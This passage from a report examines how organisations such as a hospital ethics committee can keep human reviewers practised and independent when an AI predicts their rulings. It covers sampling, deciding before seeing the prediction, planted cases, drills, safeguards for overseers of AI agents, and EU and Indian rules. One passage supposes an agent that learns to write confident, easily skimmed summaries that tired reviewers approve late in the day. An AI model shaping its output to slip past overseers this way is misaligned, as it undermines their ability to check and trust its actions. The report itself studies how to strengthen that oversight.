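A disagreement rate of 10% may also be better than it looks, because two panels reviewing the same application can reach different decisions. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. A predictor that disagreed with one committee on a fifth of the submissions would have matched it more closely than the other committee did. A hospital could measure how often its own reviewers disagree by sending some applications to two panels, though this would double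 the reviewing work for those applications.

When the rate rises, the cause could be the system, the applications or the committee. To help tell these apart, members can rule again, with names removed, on some applications that the committee decided before the system arrived. If they now rule differently, the committee has changed, perhaps for the better.

### Random cases and hard cases

A random sample of cases measures the system's error rate without bias but gives reviewers poor practice, since most of the cases are routine. Cases where the system's predictions have low confidence give better practice but don't reveal the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

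A hospital can combine the two. Suppose the system is confident about 1,800 of 2,000 applications and unsure about 200, and the committee would disagree with it on 5% of the first group and 55% of the second, or 10% overall. The committee has time for 80 cases:

| How the hospital picks 80 cases | Hard cases the committee sees | Margin of error for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 2,000 | About 8 | ±6.6 points |
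| 40 at random from each group | 40 | ±6.3 points |

The second method gives the committee five times as many hard cases and measures the overall rate at least as well, but the hospital has to weight the two groups by their real sizes. If it only counted disagreements among the 80 cases, it would get 30%, three times the true rate. The method also gives less protection if the system is poor at estimating its own uncertainty, because its worst mistakes will then be in the larger group, where the committee checks only one case in 45.

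### Whether a sampled ruling has to take effect

In Christiano's version, the ruling on a sampled case need not decide that case. Members might take less care over a ruling that changes nothing, and mock-jury experiments give mixed evidence about this. David Wilson and Edward Donnerstein (1977) found that students who believed their verdict would have real consequences were more likely to convict than students who knew the case was hypothetical. Norbert Kerr and colleagues (1979) found little difference. Neither experiment involved experienced decision-makers or people who had judged hypothetical cases for years.

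Research on accountability suggests that reviewers can get good practice from making rulings that have no effect. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think hardest when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When they do know the audience's views, they tend to shift towards them. A committee could therefore explain its sampled rulings to an outside panel that hasn't seen the prediction. If members expect the hospital's management to score them against the system, they have a reason to guess the system's prediction.

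The committee's rulings must take effect if they are to be legitimate. A committee whose refusals never stop a study has no authority, and patients who learned that a study had gone ahead despite a refusal would be right to complain. But when rulings are binding, a researcher whose study is chosen at random for committee review waits two months while her colleagues get an answer within the hour. The hospital could let low-risk studies start on a predicted approval and allow the committee to stop them later, but this would be indefensible for a study whose first dose could kill someone.

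Random sampling therefore preserves members' skill if it gives them enough cases, and it lets them apply their own standards. Its effect on legitimacy depends on whether the rulings are binding and on whether people accept being chosen by lot, which no survey seems to have measured.

### Deciding before seeing the prediction

Reviewers who receive AI advice on every case still see enough cases, but they may follow the advice instead of thinking for themselves. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

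One remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a design feature that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. The designs were more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced how often they followed wrong suggestions, so a company that goes by its users' satisfaction will probably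 remove them.

Deciding first can also make experts stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer didn't make them slower, which removes one common objection to deciding first. However, if the tool is more accurate than the reviewers, their extra independence will produce more mistakes.

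A record of reviewers' first answers is useful even when they then change their minds. In the earlier example, reviewers would have disagreed with the system in 200 of 1,000 cases but gave way in 150 of them. Final rulings show only the 50 remaining disagreements. If the hospital also records first answers, it can find the 150 changes and have someone check whether they were improvements. But the first answers may not be fully independent, because a reviewer who knows that a prediction is coming may put little effort into her own answer or try to match the prediction.

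First answers may help with a danger that arises even when the AI makes no mistakes. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Schwartz (2026), an American judge, calls it "discretion flattening". The law often allows several outcomes and leaves the judge to weigh the factors. A polished analysis recommending one reasonable outcome can make it look like the only one, and the judge may never notice that she had a choice. Schwartz acknowledges that persuasive briefs have always done this to some extent, but she cites research suggesting that people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm. She also cites experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which using AI made people more confident even after it had misled them.

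Before seeing the AI's recommendation, a judge could write down every outcome she would consider defensible, such as any sentence between 20 and 36 months. Asking her for one provisional answer would only partly address this problem. She would have to work from the file itself, because an AI summary could shape her view before she wrote anything down. If her ranges narrowed over the years towards what the system usually recommends, the court would have a measurable sign that her sense of her own discretion was shrinking. No court seems to have tried this.

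Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's prediction protects their independent standards in that case, and probably some of their skill, because they do the thinking themselves. It can't remove criteria they have already absorbed from years of the system's decisions. It also does little for legitimacy unless the people affected know about it, since the surveys found them about as satisfied with a brief human review as with a thorough one.

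### Planted test cases and the rarity effect

Airport security staff look at thousands of bags for each one that contains a weapon. To keep them alert, many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, she sees a message that it was a test. If she lets the bag through, the software shows her what she missed. The airport also gets a record of how often each screener catches the fakes.

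One reason to keep reviewers practised is that people miss more of what they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening practice over nine months, so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

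In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people who rarely encounter a target mostly become more willing to conclude that nothing is there, rather than less able to recognise it. Short bursts of practice, with frequent targets and feedback on their answers, made people more careful when targets became rare again, but they also raised more false alarms. For an ethics committee, that would mean more needless queries about sound studies.

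A committee that decides 40 random applications a year may go decades without seeing a dangerous one. If the hospital adds four planted dangerous applications each year, about 9% of the files that members read will contain a serious danger. That might be enough to change how members read, but four a year are too few to measure how well they catch dangers. If the committee catches 14 of 20 planted dangers over five years, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. Airports can test individual screeners with planted threats because each screener looks at so many bags. European aviation security rules count these tests as a screener's regular training only if she spends at least a third of her working hours on the machine. Otherwise she needs at least six hours of separate training and testing every six months.

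Finding a weapon in a picture is also quite unlike finding a flaw in a 200-page protocol. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a closer test, sending papers with nine major planted errors to 607 people who reviewed for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average, and a short training course helped only slightly. These were practising reviewers, so a hospital that plants errors for the first time may find that its committee was never very good at catching them. It should therefore start planting errors before it introduces the predictor, so that it can tell whether the committee gets worse afterwards.

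Most planted cases need a known right answer, so they test skill better than standards, but pairs of cases can test standards too. In 1985 Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin reported sending invented research proposals to 157 university ethics committees. The committees were about twice as likely to reject proposals with politically sensitive aims as those without. A hospital could plant two applications that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's fame, and compare the rulings.

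The planted cases have to be written convincingly, because reviewers who recognise a fake will treat it differently. Having the predictor write them would take little effort, but it will tend to include dangers that it can detect, and the hospital most needs the committee to catch those the predictor misses. The hospital also has to keep the planted cases and the rulings on them out of the predictor's training data, or the predictor will learn from a false picture of what researchers propose.

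### Drills, simulators and moot cases

People doing a drill know it is practice, unlike reviewers who are given planted cases. Airline pilots in the United States must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days before they can fly passengers, and they can do them in an approved simulator. Regulators therefore treat the skill as one that expires, even for a pilot with 20 years' experience. The rule is a safety minimum and wasn't derived from an experiment on how fast judgement fades.

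The best evidence on frequency comes from a simpler skill. Robert Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomised 167 hospital staff to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR, at different intervals and tested them after a year:

| Interval between practice sessions | Share who performed excellent CPR after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

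Practising chest compressions every three months was much less effective than practising every month, and hardly better than every six. An ethics committee may not need monthly drills, because chest compressions are a physical skill that a machine can score immediately, and committee members use related knowledge in their other work. But the result suggests that two meetings a year are unlikely to keep members in practice, especially as the older research on disuse found that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

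Monthly drills would use a small part of the time the predictor saves. If two members used to spend an hour each on every one of the 2,000 applications, the predictor saves about 500 working days a year. Half a day of drills a month for all nine members would take 54 of those days. But management may cut the drills first because they produce nothing visible.

Courts and committees can use moot cases, which are invented or old files that members decide as if they were real. With old files, the hospital sometimes knows what happened next, so a member who approves a study might then learn that it injured six people. She would rarely get that feedback from her real rulings. New members could work through a hundred old applications and compare their rulings and reasons with those of the committee that decided them when it had a full caseload, but only if that committee wrote down its reasons.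 This might give new members some of the experience they missed, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

Moot cases without a right answer can also show whether members still think for themselves. In a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, 50 US federal judges received identical files and proposed a sentence for each defendant. In 16 of the 20 cases, they disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. That much disagreement is alarming for defendants, but it showed that the judges had standards of their own. If members of an ethics committee voted privately on the same kind of file every year, a steady fall in disagreement would be a reason to investigate whether they had learned from each other, as committee members should, or had all learned from the AI system.

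Bainbridge recommended simulators for plant operators but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Similarly, a drill prepares ethics committee members for the kinds of danger its designer has thought of, but the committee matters most when a researcher proposes something new. Randomly sampled real cases are better preparation for new proposals, though few such cases are novel.

Drills keep reviewers skilled, and moot cases argued in a group can help them keep independent standards. Neither adds to the oversight body's legitimacy if held in private. A hospital could let researchers and patients watch, but reviewers might then hold back the tentative objections that make the exercise worthwhile.

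### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

The most complete list of safeguards comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who argue in their August 2026 paper that developers and deployers should treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the abilities of the agent. Developers would build some of the safeguards into the software, and the organisations that deploy it would provide the rest. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own, so the evidence in the last column comes from elsewhere:

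| Type of safeguard | Examples | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record a view before seeing the AI's; choose whether to see it at all; answer questions such as what evidence would change your mind | Experiments on deciding first and on seeing advice only on request |
| Better-chosen decisions | Limit what the agent may do without approval; review related actions in one batch; let software check what needs no judgement | Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with human testers covers software checks |
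| Monitoring the overseer | Track review times, overrides and requests for evidence; plant known errors | Long use of planted threats in airports |
| Training | Do the task regularly without AI; learn to criticise AI output; learn to notice one's own fatigue | Trials of regular practice in other fields; little benefit from short courses for journal reviewers |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | Indirect evidence that attention falls with the number of prompts |
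| Roles | Choose competent overseers; keep them separate from people who profit from approval; reward careful review | No known trial with overseers of AI agents |

Mitchell and colleagues mark two of the monitoring methods as new. One tracks whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, on the theory that a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other tracks changes in the agent's style as the reviewer tires, since an agent that learns from approvals could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries late in the day, when reviewers are more likely to approve them. Neither method has been tested in the field, and a drop in questions could also mean that the reviewer has become more expert.

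They concede that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If a hospital rewards long review times, members can leave a file open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game, because the easiest way to catch them is to read the file.

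Many of these proposals, such as breaks and shifts, are meant for someone who approves an agent's actions all day. A committee that meets twice a year instead needs the regular unaided work that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for preserving expertise, though they don't say how much is enough. They sensibly recommend combining several safeguards, because each addresses a different failure, but a hospital that adopted them all at once couldn't tell which ones worked. It could introduce them one at a time, or in some departments before others.

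They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a real difference, but much of their evidence that people aren't adapting comes from self-reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays, neither of which shows what a reviewer will be able to do after five years.

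### What European and Indian rules require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support those people.

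Neither article requires overseers to practise without AI, decide before seeing its output or pass any test. A hospital or court could argue that the requirement for "necessary competence" covers regular drills, but without an agreed way to measure competence, a regulator would struggle to prove that a committee lacked it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since knowing about a bias doesn't stop people from having it.

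Article 14 comes closer to requiring independent human judgement in one case. If a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though both know which match the system proposed. There are exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses listed in the act's third annex. These include AI that helps courts interpret facts and law. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards detailing the requirements were late. It isn't clear that the annex covers a system that predicts the rulings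 of a hospital's ethics committee.

The same amendments weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must support its development but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This matters less for a review body than it seems, because a committee member could know a lot about AI and still be unable to spot a dangerous dose.

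India has proposed stricter rules for its courts. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft released for comment in June, would forbid courts to use AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". That would rule out predicted review in courts and tribunals, warnings like those used in China, and even running a predictor in the background just to check a court's own consistency. AI could still do legal research and summarise documents, but judges would have to independently evaluate any output that bears on a ruling or sentence. The ban applies only to AI that assists in court processes, so companies and lawyers could keep settling disputes according to AI forecasts, and fewer cases might reach a judge.

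Two of the draft's provisions are relevant to lost practice. The first would require each High Court to have a fallback plan for keeping essential work going, by manual or other means, if an AI system fails, and to test the plan periodically. This is the closest either set of rules comes to a compulsory drill, but it tests whether the court can keep running, and a court could pass without any judge writing a judgment unaided. The second calls for a collection of guidance and lessons from AI failures, to preserve competence "despite changes in staff or composition", although this competence is again mostly about AI. The compulsory training covers how AI works, its errors and the law on its use, but doesn't mention practising research or reasoning without it.

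The draft would also make some of the monitoring that Mitchell and colleagues propose illegal in Indian courts. It bans using AI for surveillance or continuous monitoring of judges unless a law specifically allows it, which protects judges' independence from whoever runs the software. Without such a law, a court could not use AI to track how long its judges spend on each file, but its staff could still prepare moot cases by hand and ask the judges to decide them.
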